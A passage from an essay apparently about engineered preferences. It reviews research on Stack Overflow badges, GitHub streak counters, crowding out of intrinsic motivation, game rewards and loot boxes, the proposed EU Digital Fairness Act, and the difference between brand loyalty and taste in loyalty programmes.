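If her days are independent, the false peak covers only the award day. If busy days cluster, the peak spreads to nearby days, but equally before and after the award as long as her general level of activity is steady. A long climb before the award and a sudden drop after it are therefore still evidence of steering. But the false peak exaggerates the effect, and it appears even in the histories of people who ignored the badge.

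### How many users respond

To estimate how many people a badge steers, Hoernle and colleagues fitted a model in which each user has her own usual level of activity and two switches. The model adds a single pattern of response to the badge, which raises activity before the award and lowers it afterwards. One switch determines whether this pattern applies to her chance of being active on a given day, and the other whether it applies to how much she does when she is active. The badge data ran from January 2017 to April 2019 and covered ten weeks on each side of the award.

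The researchers tested several versions of the model on records they had held back. For the Electorate badge, the version with switches predicted these records better than the versions in which the badge affected nobody or affected everybody in the same way.

| Group among 5,701 Electorate earners | Share | Behaviour around the award |
|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 63.2% | No change of pace |
| Did more on active days | 19.8% | Sped up, then carried on at a lower rate |
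| Steered in both respects | 13.5% | Sped up strongly, then fell to almost nothing |
| Changed only how often they were active | 3.5% | Active on fewer days afterwards |

Only the second group behaves as the 2013 model predicts. The people whose activity fell to almost nothing had dropped well below their usual level, and a sample limited to users who stayed active for 60 days would have missed many of them. Hoernle and colleagues estimate that roughly 5 to 30% of earners were steered across the rewards they studied and over 60% were not, though the Electorate figures are slightly above that range. The low end comes from reputation points, which users earn mainly when others approve of their posts. About 96% of those who reached 1,000 points, which unlocks extra privileges, did not change pace.

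"Not steered" has a narrow meaning here, because the method detects users who speed up as they near a badge, much as coffee-shop customers buy more often as they near a free cup. A user who votes at the same rate for a year because she wants the badge would count as unsteered, and so would one who stays on the site because there is always another badge to earn.

The researchers also surveyed 70 users. Of these, 87% said they took part to increase their knowledge, and 24% said they took part to earn badges. Among those who voted, 13% gave badges as a reason. These answers fit the model's estimates fairly well. But most respondents also said that the privileges attached to reputation motivated them, although hardly anybody in the data had sped up to reach one. They may have misjudged their motives, or privileges may encourage steady effort without making people speed up. Respondents volunteered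 by clicking on an advertisement, so they may not have been typical.

Kuśmierczyk and Nørvåg (2018) got higher figures with a different method in *On Validation and Predictability of Digital Badges' Influence on Individual Users*. They tested whether each user's rate changed more at the award than at random dates in that user's history, and refined the results using age, location and other characteristics. They judged that a badge for 50 edits to the site's topic descriptions had influenced 58% of its earners, and that one for 500 edits to posts had influenced 47%. They concluded that the others had earned the badges by chance during their normal activity. The two studies used different years and partly different badges, so the methods may not explain the whole gap between their figures. Both found that many people earned badges for things they were doing anyway.

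### When a site introduces a badge

When a platform introduces a badge for something users could already do, researchers can compare users who were offered the badge with earlier users who were not. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez (2017), in *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges*, studied three badges that Stack Overflow introduced in July 2010, each for doing something once. Tag Editor rewards a user's first edit to the description of a topic label. Promoter rewards offering a bounty, paid in the user's own reputation points, for an answer to her own question, and Investor rewards offering one for an answer to someone else's question.

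After the launch, the rate at which eligible users made their first edit to a description rose more than fourfold, and so did the rate at which they first offered a bounty on another person's question. Neither increase faded, and bounties on people's own questions did not change significantly. The researchers ran the same analysis on many dates when no badge had appeared, and only the changes for Tag Editor and Investor stood out from the ordinary fluctuations on those dates.

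Their explanation is that somebody who wants her own question answered already has a reason to offer a bounty. In their account, a person acts when the benefit of acting, less the effort, exceeds some minimum. A badge adds to the benefit, so it changes the behaviour only of people who would otherwise have fallen short of that minimum. The results for topic labels fit this account. The rate of new descriptions rose about tenfold for the less popular half of labels, where a description would help few readers, but did not change for the most popular 1%.

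A fourfold rise implies that, without the badge, about three in four of the first edits made after its launch would not have happened when they did. But part of the rise may be due to publicity, since Stack Overflow had only just begun to let users write these descriptions and some may have learned from the badge that they could.

Tag Editor and Investor were typical in having an effect. Bornfeld and Rafaeli (2017), in *Gamifying with badges*, examined 22 badge launches on three sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, and found that most had the desired effect. In an experiment on PeerWise, where students write and answer practice questions, students who saw badges answered more questions and were active on more days than students who did not see them. They wrote no more questions, and their answers were no less accurate.

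### GitHub removes its streak counters

On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed the lengths of developers' current and longest streaks of daily contributions from their profiles without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Lukas Moldon, Markus Strohmaier and Johannes Wachs reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from their activity records.

Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in the first weeks of 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began a year later. The share of work done at weekends also fell slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0% among developers who achieved streaks of 20 days or more, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point among all developers. When the researchers repeated the weekend analysis with false removal dates, they found no drop as large in any earlier week of 2016, though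 they found similar drops in some weeks that autumn.

The most telling change was a drop in days with exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak alive. In streaks of 60 days or more, these fell from 36% of days to 32%. Before the removal, they were especially common towards the end of long streaks. Some developers had apparently been making one small contribution just to keep their streak count going.

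Other developers seem not to have needed the counter. The number of people on streaks of more than 200 days did not change immediately after it was removed. More than 1,600 developers in the sample had joined public challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many of them gave up just after the removal, but others kept working toward the number they had adopted from the challenge, reaching day 100 without a counter and then stopping before day 105.

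Moldon and colleagues also argue that the counters led developers to imitate one another, because streaking became less correlated between people who followed each other after the counters were removed. This is less convincing, since streaks had also become rarer. Compared with chance, a developer with a 32-day streak was about nine times as likely to have a contact on a streak before the removal, and about ten times as likely a year later.

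GitHub removed the streak counters from everyone at once, so there was no group that kept them to compare against, and some of the difference between early 2016 and early 2017 may have other causes. GitHub kept the coloured calendar of daily activity on each profile, so developers could still show off an unbroken run of active days. The study therefore measures the effect of removing the number, which may be smaller than the effect of removing the whole display.

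### Recent trials of streaks

Researchers who add a streak can assign it at random. Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2026), in *Streaks to Success*, did this with 60,000 Peruvian primary-school pupils who had used an app that set 30 mathematics exercises a week. Over six weeks of the summer holidays, some families received messages about the child's streak of completed sets. Others received either personal reminders with praise or a general reminder, and a control group received no messages.

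Few pupils practised in the holidays. In the control group, 5.3% used the app at least once. Streak messages raised this by 2.8 percentage points and personal reminders by 3.8. Among pupils who used the app, those who received streak messages used it in more weeks. Multiplying the share of pupils who used the app by the share of weeks in which they used it gives average use of about 1.7% of weeks in the control group, 3.3% with streak messages and 3.5% with personal reminders. Streak messages roughly doubled use, but so did friendly reminders that never mentioned a streak. Without the reminder groups, the researchers might have credited the streak with an effect that any personal attention could produce.

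Pupils who received streak messages also scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group on a final test. However, only about 1,500 children took the test, and pupils in the streak group were more likely to take it. The streak group did not score significantly higher than the groups that received reminders.

Companies run such trials themselves but publish few details. According to Aulagnon and colleagues, Duolingo has reported that highlighting streaks raised daily users by 1% and the share of learners still active after 14 days by 3%. Khan Academy, an online teaching site, dropped its streaks because losing one for reasons outside their control could discourage learners.

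Streaks can also make people work more for less money. In six experiments with 4,493 participants, *The Motivating Power of Streaks* (2025) found that people completed more tasks when their pay rose with each consecutive task than when they received a higher, constant rate. The requirement to work without a break caused the increase, which rising pay alone did not explain. So how much people work for a reward does not reliably show how much they value it.

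### Crowding out

Taking a reward away may not simply undo the effect of adding it. People who have received a reward for something they enjoyed may do less of it afterwards than if nobody had rewarded them. Psychologists call this crowding out, or the undermining effect.

The idea was surprising when Edward Deci tested it around 1970. Behaviourism then dominated psychology, and behaviourists explained what people do by the rewards and punishments that follow it (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019, *Beyond Reinforcement*). Deci (1971, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*) studied how rewards affect intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In his best-known experiment, students solved puzzles in three sessions, and half of them were paid for their solutions in the second session only. In each session Deci left them alone for a while, free to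 read magazines or continue with the puzzles, and recorded how long they continued.

Students who had been paid tended to lose interest between the first session and the third, compared with unpaid students. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. The samples were small, with 24 students in each of two laboratory experiments and eight in a field experiment, so the results needed confirmation.

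Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar effect in 1973 among nursery-school children who already liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had expected the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. Interest fell only when children drew in order to get the certificate, since those who received it as a surprise showed no such drop. Michael Ross later found that even an expected reward did not reduce interest if nothing drew the children's attention to it.

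*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. It examined free-choice behaviour, meaning what people did when no reward was on offer. Rewards for taking part reduced this behaviour by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If such behaviour follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about 66% of unrewarded people.

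According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, a 1994 review by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that rewards undermined interest only minimally and that the effect was largely unimportant for education policy. Deci and colleagues called the review seriously flawed, partly because it combined interesting tasks with dull ones, where people had little interest to undermine. In a new review in 2001, Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, separated the two kinds of task. They found that rewards raised motivation for dull tasks but could lower it for interesting ones if people expected a tangible reward that had little to do with how well they performed. By then the disagreement was mostly about how often these conditions occur outside the laboratory.

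A streak comes close to meeting the conditions under which experiments found that rewards crowd out people's own interest in an activity. Learners know about it in advance, and it grows whether they practise well or badly. But it isn't money or a prize, and some people take it as praise. The experiments also used short sessions, so they are weak evidence about a streak someone has kept for 300 days. Crowding out might explain why some Stack Overflow users almost stopped voting after earning their badge, but they may instead have been tired from voting so much to earn it, or never have cared about voting.

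### What removal identifies

Because of crowding out, a removal test needs two comparisons. Let R be the number of lessons a learner takes each week with the counter, A the number after the company removes it, and B the number she would take at the same point if she had never had one. R − A is the part of her current behaviour that depends on the counter, and A − B is the counter's lasting effect after removal.

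Suppose a learner does four lessons a week before a counter is introduced and seven while it is there (all these numbers are invented). If she does three after it is removed, she has lost the three lessons the counter added and one more, as crowding out would predict. If she does five, the counter has left her doing one more lesson a week than she otherwise would. A study that measures only the periods during and after the counter cannot distinguish a learner whose interest the counter damaged from one who had little interest to begin with. The study of GitHub's removal of its counters has this limitation, because it did not observe developers before the counters existed. Deci's design avoids it by measuring behaviour before the payments and including people who were never paid.

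Users may also react to the removal itself. Unlike a badge earner, who no longer has a reason to vote once she has the badge, a learner whose counter vanishes has lost something, and she may quit for a month out of annoyance before coming back. A researcher who measured A in the first week would overestimate how much the learner's practice depended on the counter. Waiting longer would give a better figure, but if another app started counting her lessons in the meantime, the researcher would underestimate it.

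### Habit or liking

Behaviour can continue after the reward has gone for reasons other than enjoyment. Deci's measure treats time spent on puzzles in a free period as a sign of interest. But later experiments in the same tradition found that people who felt a task tested their worth could persist in the free period without enjoying it, apparently to prove themselves.

Habit is the more common rival explanation. A reward that makes somebody practise every evening can easily create a habit that outlasts the reward. The same ambiguity arises when a payment discourages something. For example, when researchers paid people to use social media less, they continued to use it less after the payments ended.

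To tell habit from enjoyment, it helps more to change something that affects only one of them than to see how long the behaviour lasts. A habit can last for years if nothing disturbs it, and people tire of things they once liked. Moving a learner's practice from bedtime to lunchtime should disrupt a habit but make little difference to someone who loves Spanish, provided that both times suit her equally. Making the lessons duller should put off someone who enjoys them sooner than someone who practises out of habit.

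Holidays and server failures broke many GitHub streaks at once. The number of developers with long streaks usually recovered in about the time it takes to build a new streak of that length, so many people must have started again almost immediately. This counts somewhat against pure habit, because a holiday interrupts the usual evening routine. It is not good evidence that developers like coding either, because many of them write code for a living and go back to it when the holiday ends.

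## Games: goals adopted for play and goals that outlast it

A streak counter adds a goal to an activity that people may already value, such as learning Spanish. In a game, the activity exists for the sake of the goal. People care about getting a ball through a hoop because basketball makes it a goal, and a designer can make players care about gold coins just by putting some on the screen and counting them. A player would not want the coins without the game, so by the counterfactual test her wish for them is not her own, even though she chose to play and probably knew what playing would involve.

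### Trying to win for the sake of trying

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for playing. In achievement play, someone wants to win because she values winning, either in itself or for what it brings, such as money or status. In striving play, she adopts the aim of winning because she values the struggle. Two friends who play chess for the struggle both try hard to win, but if one resigned on the second move, the other would be disappointed despite winning.

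Nguyen's clearest evidence that people play this way comes from party games such as Twister. Falling over is the fun part, but only if everybody is trying to stay up. For a few minutes, players have to want to stay up for the sake of that fun.

A striving player therefore has two preferences. The designer supplied her wish for the coins, and she drops it when the game ends. Her wish to play can rest on her own evaluation of playing, so adopting the designer's goal can be her choice. That is more doubtful when the goal outlasts the enjoyment, as when a player logs in every day to collect a bonus in a game that now bores her.

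One way to tell the two kinds of player apart is to offer them the result without the struggle. Someone who wants the result should accept, and a striving player should refuse. Mobile games make a similar offer when they sell skips past difficult stretches, but the sales are poor evidence of which kind of player is buying, because the seller has a reason to make those stretches tedious.

Changing the difficulty is a fairer test. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Online World Less Addictive*, the marketing researchers Paulo Albuquerque and Yulia Nevskaya summarise their work on the online role-playing game World of Warcraft. They report that skilled players generally played more when the game was easier, but veterans tended to lose interest as it became less challenging. Striving play predicts the veterans' loss of interest, though they may also have had less left to earn.

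### Value capture

People can also adopt a game-like goal in ordinary life and never give it up. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sets three conditions for this. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present a simplified version of them, usually a number. That version, exactly as given, then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. Nguyen's example is a couple who ruined a relative's European holiday by refusing to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits.

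A person can use a number without undergoing value capture. She may count steps for a few months, ask herself whether she feels any healthier, and stop counting if she doesn't. She is still judging the count by her own idea of health. If she were captured, the count would have replaced that idea or become her only way of applying it.

The argument that this does harm runs as follows:

1. People's lives go better when they adjust their values in light of what it is like to live by them, treating interest as a sign of a good fit and boredom as a sign of a bad one.
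2. To make these adjustments, they need control over the details of what they value.
3. A measure that works for a large institution has to be easy to count and the same for everyone, so the people who adopt it cannot change its details.
4. A value-captured person lets such a measure guide her as it stands.
5. So her values will probably suit her less well than values she had adjusted herself.

Nguyen takes the first premise from the philosopher Elijah Millgram and illustrates it from his own rock climbing. He was miserable while he tried to climb ever harder grades and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. But he was able to notice that a ready-made measure was making him miserable and change his aim. 99% Invisible's *The Score* tells a similar story about his career. He was so bored that he nearly quit his profession, then abandoned its metrics and followed his curiosity. A measure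 can dominate someone for years without removing the signs that it fits badly, such as boredom or misery, so the harm depends on how often people notice those signs and are free to act on them.

The third premise is most convincing for official rankings. Nguyen relies on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that most prospective American law students came to care directly about a magazine's ranking of law schools. A student cannot change the ranking's formula to suit her interest in, say, immigration law, but an app could let each learner choose whether to count words, minutes or conversations.

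One objection is that clear measures help people do what they already want to do. Many people buy a Fitbit or use Duolingo because points and levels help them overcome weakness of will. Nguyen accepts this and does not claim that value capture is always wrong. He describes a trade-off between efficiency and fit, in which people see the benefits more easily than the drawbacks. The trade-off is worthwhile for some people, such as a nurse who needs 800 words of Spanish by March and loses little by planning her evenings around a word count. The conclusion is also only about how well two values fit a person, and a value that fits her perfectly but that she never acts on may do her less good than a crude one she does act on.

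Nguyen's argument about value capture does not depend on anyone deceiving the learner or overriding her judgement. He counts fully informed, voluntary cases as value capture, and he gave up an earlier version of the argument that treated value capture as a violation of autonomy. So a captured preference need not be an engineered one. A learner can choose to let her points determine her goal, approve of that choice on reflection, and still have a goal that suits her badly.

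Surveys may miss value capture because people can keep describing their values in the old terms. A learner may sincerely say that she wants to talk to people in Spanish, yet judge each week by her points total. To find out which goal guides her choices, researchers could offer her half an hour with a Spanish speaker or half an hour of easy review, and vary which one earns points. If she always picks the option that earns points, she is choosing for the points rather than for the chance to speak Spanish.

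### Coins that players could ignore

Designers can give optional goals to a random subset of a game's players, which makes the goals' effects easier to study. Andersen, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *On the Harmfulness of Secondary Game Objectives*, did this with two free browser games they had built. In Refraction, players split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships, and in Hello Worlds, they move through several worlds at once. About 27,000 new players each received, at random, a version with no coins, one with optional coins that led away from the simplest solution to a level, or one with optional coins along that solution.

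| Version | Refraction, median player | Hello Worlds, median player |
|---|---|---|
| No coins | 20 levels, 19.5 minutes | 7 levels, 8 minutes |
| Coins off the path | 17 levels, 19 minutes | 4 levels, 6 minutes |
| Coins on the path | 20 levels, 20.5 minutes | 7 levels, 8.5 minutes |

Players completed fewer levels when the coins were off the path. Median playing time fell slightly in Refraction, and the fall in Hello Worlds could have been due to chance, but the coins made some players leave sooner and others stay longer. In Refraction, they made little difference to people who left in the first 15 minutes. Players who stayed for between 15 and 80 minutes left up to 10 minutes sooner with off-path coins, while the longest-playing 10% stayed even longer. Andersen and colleagues estimated that the coins drove away about four times as many Refraction players as they held. In Hello Worlds,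 the two groups were about equal in size.

This is puzzling on a simple revealed-preference view, because an extra option should not drive anybody away. A player who does not want the coins should be able to ignore them. Apparently many people could not, perhaps because an uncollected coin made a finished level feel unfinished. They had agreed to play a puzzle game, and the coins added a second goal, which they took up without asking whether it would make playing more enjoyable. But some people may have left early because harder puzzles satisfied them sooner, not because they were frustrated. The researchers recorded what players did without asking them why.

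In Refraction, 21.0% of players came back for another session when there were coins on the path, compared with 19.5% when there were none. The coins also showed players where the solution was, so the hint may have helped more than the reward. A version with hints but no coins would have separated the two effects.

Andersen and colleagues concluded that off-path coins encourage expert players to play longer. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it compared the longest-playing tenth of each group, and these may be different kinds of players. The coins might have turned some casual players into collectors while driving away some experts. Researchers could check by introducing coins only after the first ten levels and sorting players by their performance before that.

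Steam and Xbox achievements are also optional goals, and many reward feats far from a game's main path. They may therefore split players in the same way, but a game that people finish over several weeks could produce quite different results from puzzles that the typical player left within 20 minutes.

### Slower rewards in World of Warcraft

In *How Should Firms Manage Excessive Product Use?* (2019), Nevskaya and Albuquerque studied World of Warcraft, a game that people play for much longer. They built a structural model of how players decide when to start playing, when to stop and how to respond to rewards. They fitted it to real behaviour, then changed the rules in the model and calculated what players would do.

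*Olin researcher uses World of Warcraft to explore screen addiction, solutions* (Miller, 2019) describes a study of 402 players and nearly 15,000 sessions. A program logged on to the game every 5 to 10 minutes and recorded which characters were present, how experienced they were and where they were playing. More than two-thirds of the players showed signs of habitual play, which averaged about 100 minutes a day.

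In the model, making players wait longer for rewards led them to play shorter sessions but stay subscribed longer. A limit of two hours a day had the same effect. The company would also gain, because subscribers paid about 50 cents a day no matter how little they played.

Miller and INSEAD Knowledge both report that messages suggesting a break fail to moderate play. According to Miller, a large group of players would respond with shorter but more frequent sessions and spend significantly more time playing overall. The explanation is that a message often arrives before a player has had enough, so she soon returns, and returning strengthens the habit. INSEAD Knowledge instead describes longer spells of intense play. A player who dismisses a reminder, or comes back ten minutes after obeying one, has therefore not necessarily thought about it and decided that she wants to play.

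The same people in the same game world stop playing sooner when the next reward is further off, which suggests that the timing of rewards steers part of an evening's play. WashU Olin's *World of Warcraft offers clues to marketers*, on a related study by the same researchers, reports that 80% of players were more responsive to rewards earned during play. But a reward in this game is often a better weapon, which changes what a player can do next. Players want the weapon partly because they want to play with it, so it is hard to separate the reward from the game.

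These results are a model's predictions and depend on its assumptions about how people decide. Records from one game also cannot show whether a player who reaches her daily limit goes to bed or opens another game. The company's gain depends on subscriptions, and a free game that earns money from purchases during play might lose money by slowing players down.

### Paying for a chance

A player who buys a loot box doesn't know what she will get. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a box costs $2 and one in 50 contains a costume she would pay $40 for, while nothing else in the boxes interests her. Each box is then worth 80 cents to her ($40/50). If she keeps buying until she gets the costume, she will spend $100 on average, and there is a 36% chance that she still won't have it after 50 boxes.

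The company's sales figures don't show why a player buys boxes to get a costume. She may not know the odds, or may overestimate her luck. She may enjoy opening boxes, in which case the money buys entertainment as well as a costume. Or she may be unable to stop.

Most research on this question has asked whether people who buy loot boxes also have gambling problems. Surveys generally find that people who spend more on loot boxes report more symptoms of problem gambling. If the correlation were 0.3 (an invented figure), differences in gambling symptoms would account statistically for 9% of the variation in spending (0.3 squared). A link of that size would matter across millions of players, but we could infer little from it about any one buyer.

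The correlation does not show what causes it. Loot boxes may teach people to gamble, people who already have a gambling problem may seek out loot boxes, or impulsive people may be prone to both. A one-time survey would find the same correlation in all three cases. If loot boxes create the craving to gamble, that craving is a strong candidate for an engineered preference. If they attract people who already had it, the company is profiting from a desire it did not create and that its customers may wish they did not have.

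If a game stopped selling loot boxes and problem gamblers then cut their spending more than other players did, the boxes had probably been drawing extra money from them. That wouldn't show that the boxes had caused their gambling problems. To study the cause, researchers would have to follow young people from before their first loot box and see whether gambling or box-buying came first. Even if box-buying came first, it might not be the cause, because an impulsive teenager might come across loot boxes earlier than casinos.

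### What odds and prices can test

Publishing the odds tests whether people buy because of a mistake. If sales of the $2 box fall when players learn that the chance is one in 50, some earlier purchases depended on a false belief. If sales don't change, the result is ambiguous, because players may not have read the odds or may not understand what they mean. Researchers could ask buyers to estimate their chance of still having no costume after 50 boxes, and see whether those who answer correctly buy less.

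Selling the costume for $40 alongside the boxes would be more informative. A player who only wants the costume would probably buy it directly. A player who understands the odds and keeps buying boxes presumably either wants the experience of opening them or cannot stop.

Showing prices in real money tests for a different mistake. Many games sell gems or coins and price items in that currency, so a player has to work out what 1,000 gems cost her. If fewer people buy an item once the screen also shows its price in euros, some buyers had been losing track of the money. But showing odds or prices can't detect compulsion. Someone who knows exactly what she is paying and how poor her chances are may carry on while wishing she could stop. Offering her a way to turn the boxes off would reveal more.

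### The proposed European rules

The proposed Digital Fairness Act may soon require game companies in the European Union to provide all three, though the European Parliament and member states can still change the proposal. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) sets out its main provisions for games.

| Feature | All players | Players under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes, card packs and prize wheels | Games show the odds and let players turn the feature off | Companies may not sell them |
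| Virtual currency bought with money | Games show what each item costs in real money | Off unless a parent approves |
| Paying to win or to progress | No ban | Companies may not sell it |

The rules for minors would apply where a game is directed at them, or where the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. A separate article covers features that encourage compulsive use. The whole act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which is short for a law that requires so much redesign, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

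Two European trade bodies called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a joint statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). They argued that it would undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings and parental controls. The consumer group BEUC welcomed the proposal.

Ilkka Paananen, who runs the Finnish games company Supercell, objected to the price rule in particular. He said "any euro figure is a guess" because players buy currency through many bundles and offers (Mobilegamer.biz, *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players*, 2026). The proposal deals with this by ignoring bonuses and promotions. If a player pays €10 for 1,000 coins and gets 250 more as a bonus, an item priced at 1,000 coins would show as €10, even though it effectively cost her €8. The displayed price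 is 25% too high, but a player who sees it still knows much more about what she is spending than one who sees only coins.

Paananen also said that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and that making it harder for the others to pay would mean fewer free games. If he is right, that would be a real loss for most players. But if only about one player in 20 pays, the company's income reflects the preferences of that small group, so revenue is a poor guide to what most players want from the game.

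The widest dispute is over which games count as aimed at minors. The industry reads the proposal as covering every game rated below 18 under PEGI, the European age-rating system. A leaked draft was narrower, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026). It let regulators use a rating as evidence and counted minors as a significant part of an audience at 25% or more. Petrov points out that since June 2026 PEGI has rated games with paid random items 16 or higher. If the industry's reading is correct, a game rated 16 because it sells loot boxes would fall under the ban on selling them to minors, and its publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling them to adults.

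If the ban passes, researchers could compare players just under 18 with players just over it to see how access to loot boxes affects their spending and gambling. But in many countries people can also start betting legally at 18, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Adults who use the off switch will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the switch's effect. A company could avoid this problem by showing the switch prominently to a random half of its players and comparing what the two halves spend.

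## Loyalty programmes: liking a brand and being held by points

Many companies take repeat purchases as a sign that customers like the brand. EMARKETER's *Evolution or alarm?* cites survey data in which 65% of marketers believed consumers come back because they love a brand, but fewer than one in four consumers named an emotional connection as their main reason for buying again.

A customer in a loyalty programme may have a stable taste for the product and would buy it just as often without the points. She may be buying sooner or more often to reach a reward she has not yet earned, which is the kind of steering that badges produce. Or she may stay because she would lose points and status by going elsewhere, which economists call a switching cost. A half-full coffee card can both encourage a customer to buy sooner and discourage her from switching shops. But a traveller who has just earned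 gold status for the coming year has no threshold left to reach for now, and would still lose her lounge access by changing airlines.

### Faster buying near the free cup

In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) studied customers of a café at an American university. Members of its loyalty programme collected one stamp for each coffee, with a limit of one per visit, and got a free coffee after ten. Hidden serial numbers on the stamps let the researchers track nearly 10,000 purchases on 949 completed cards.

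The average time between purchases fell by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the beginning of the card to the end. A growing coffee habit could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers looked at 110 customers who filled a second card. These customers waited about 2.1 days before the last purchase on their first card. At the start of the second they waited 3.1 days, almost as long as at the start of the first, and then they sped up again. A growing habit should not reset after a free coffee. Another 42 customers received a flat $20 to carry cards that earned no rewards, and they slowed down as their cards filled.

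Kivetz and colleagues calculated that a typical member bought 11 coffees a month instead of the nine she would have bought at her opening pace. This assumes she would have bought nine without the programme, which the study did not measure. The effect was larger if the card sped her up from the first stamp, and smaller if she was only bringing forward coffees she would have bought a week later. The figures also describe people who finished their cards. The researchers bought back 73 unfinished cards and found that the owners had not sped up.

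### Two stamps for nothing

Customers could have sensible reasons to hurry near the end of a card. With one stamp to go, a single purchase earns the whole free coffee, and it arrives this week instead of next month. To test whether these reasons fully explained the hurry, Kivetz and colleagues randomly gave 108 customers one of two cards. One had ten blank spaces, and the other had twelve, with two already stamped as a joining offer. Both required ten purchases for the same free coffee, but customers took an average of 15.6 days to make them with the blank card and 12.7 days with the pre-stamped card.

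Let r be the number of stamps a card requires and n the number it already has. Someone weighing costs and benefits should care about r − n, the number of coffees still to buy, which is 10 for both cards. The researchers proposed that people respond instead to the fraction of the distance left:

d = (r − n) / r

At the start, d is 10/10 = 1 for the blank card and 10/12 = 0.83 for the card with free stamps. The free stamps change this fraction without changing the cost or value of the reward, so the experiment isolates the effect of presentation. Comparing the start and end of an ordinary card cannot isolate that effect, because the fraction and the number of coffees left both fall as the card fills.

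Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze ran a similar experiment at a car wash, published in 2006 as *The Endowed Progress Effect*. They handed out 300 cards, half with eight blank spaces and half with ten spaces, two of them already stamped. Either way, customers had to buy eight washes to get a free one. Of those with blank cards, 19% eventually claimed it, compared with 34% of those with a head start. The free stamps therefore affected whether people finished as well as how fast.

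The stamps might also work as a small gift that makes customers feel grateful, or people might hate to waste them. To test the second idea, Kivetz and colleagues asked 118 railway travellers to imagine losing a card from a pizza restaurant. People minded more if they had earned two stamps by buying pizzas than if the restaurant had given them the stamps for free, and they minded losing free stamps no more than losing a blank card. This counts against the idea that people hate to waste the stamps, though imagined annoyance is weak evidence about why people buy coffee. The test doesn't rule out gratitude.

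Evidence from other settings is mixed. Kivetz and colleagues also studied a website that gave a $25 gift certificate for rating 51 songs, and its users visited more often and rated more songs per visit as they approached the total. Viard and Hartmann (2007), in *Do Frequency Reward Programs Create Switching Costs?*, looked for the same pattern at a Californian golf course that gave a free round after ten paid ones. Among the 200 golfers who earned a reward, the average gap between rounds was 13.9 days at the first credit and 12.5 days at the ninth, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a 20% fall, as in the café, would have been only about 2.8 days and within the margin of error, so the golf data neither confirm nor contradict the coffee result.

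### How different tastes can look like loyalty

Purchase records can suggest that past purchases hold people even when there is no programme at all. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all shoppers buy brand A in 90% of weeks and the other half buy it in 10%. Otherwise they buy brand B, and each week's choice is independent of the one before. Of the people who buy A this week, nine in ten belong to the group that favours it. The chance that a buyer of A buys it again next week is therefore

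0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By the same reasoning, a buyer of B has an 18% chance of choosing A next week. An analyst who pools all the shoppers will see that people who bought A choose it again the next week 82% of the time, while people who bought B choose A only 18% of the time. The analyst may conclude that buying A makes people far more likely to buy it again, although no purchase affected any other.

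Shoppers who all have the same tastes could also repeat last week's brand 82% of the time because they bought it last week. This is state dependence, a causal effect of past choices on present ones. Two consecutive weeks of data would look the same in both cases, but a third week would let analysts tell them apart.

| Bought two weeks ago, then last week | Chance of A now, if tastes differ | Chance of A now, if only last week's purchase matters |
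|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 89% | 82% |
| B, then A | 50% | 82% |
| A, then B | 50% | 18% |
| B, then B | 11% | 18% |

If shoppers simply have different stable tastes, an old purchase is as useful as a recent one for working out what someone likes. If shoppers are state dependent, so that only last week's purchase affects this week's, older purchases add no further information. Real shoppers are harder to classify because tastes also drift. Someone who buys orange juice every week of a hot summer may look state dependent when she is buying it because of the heat.

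### Separating taste from state dependence

The economist James Heckman analysed this problem in 1981, using employment as his main example. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may have damaged their prospects, or they may differ from other workers in ways that were not recorded. A job this year would improve a person's chances next year only in the first case.

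Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi applied the distinction to groceries in 2010, using panels that record the same households' purchases over a long period. In simplified form, their model gives household h a utility from buying brand j in week t of

u = α − ηp + γs + ε

Here α is the household's lasting taste for the brand, p is the price and η is how much the household minds paying it. The variable s equals 1 if the household bought this brand last time and 0 otherwise, so γ measures state dependence. ε covers everything else that varies from week to week.

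Discounts help separate α from γ. If a price cut draws a household from its usual brand to another, and it stays with the new brand after the price goes back up, a fixed taste cannot explain why. The researchers let tastes vary very flexibly across households, because any differences in taste that a model leaves out can look like state dependence. They still found state dependence for margarine and refrigerated orange juice. The effect vanished when they shuffled the order of each household's purchases, which preserves its tastes but scrambles what it bought last.

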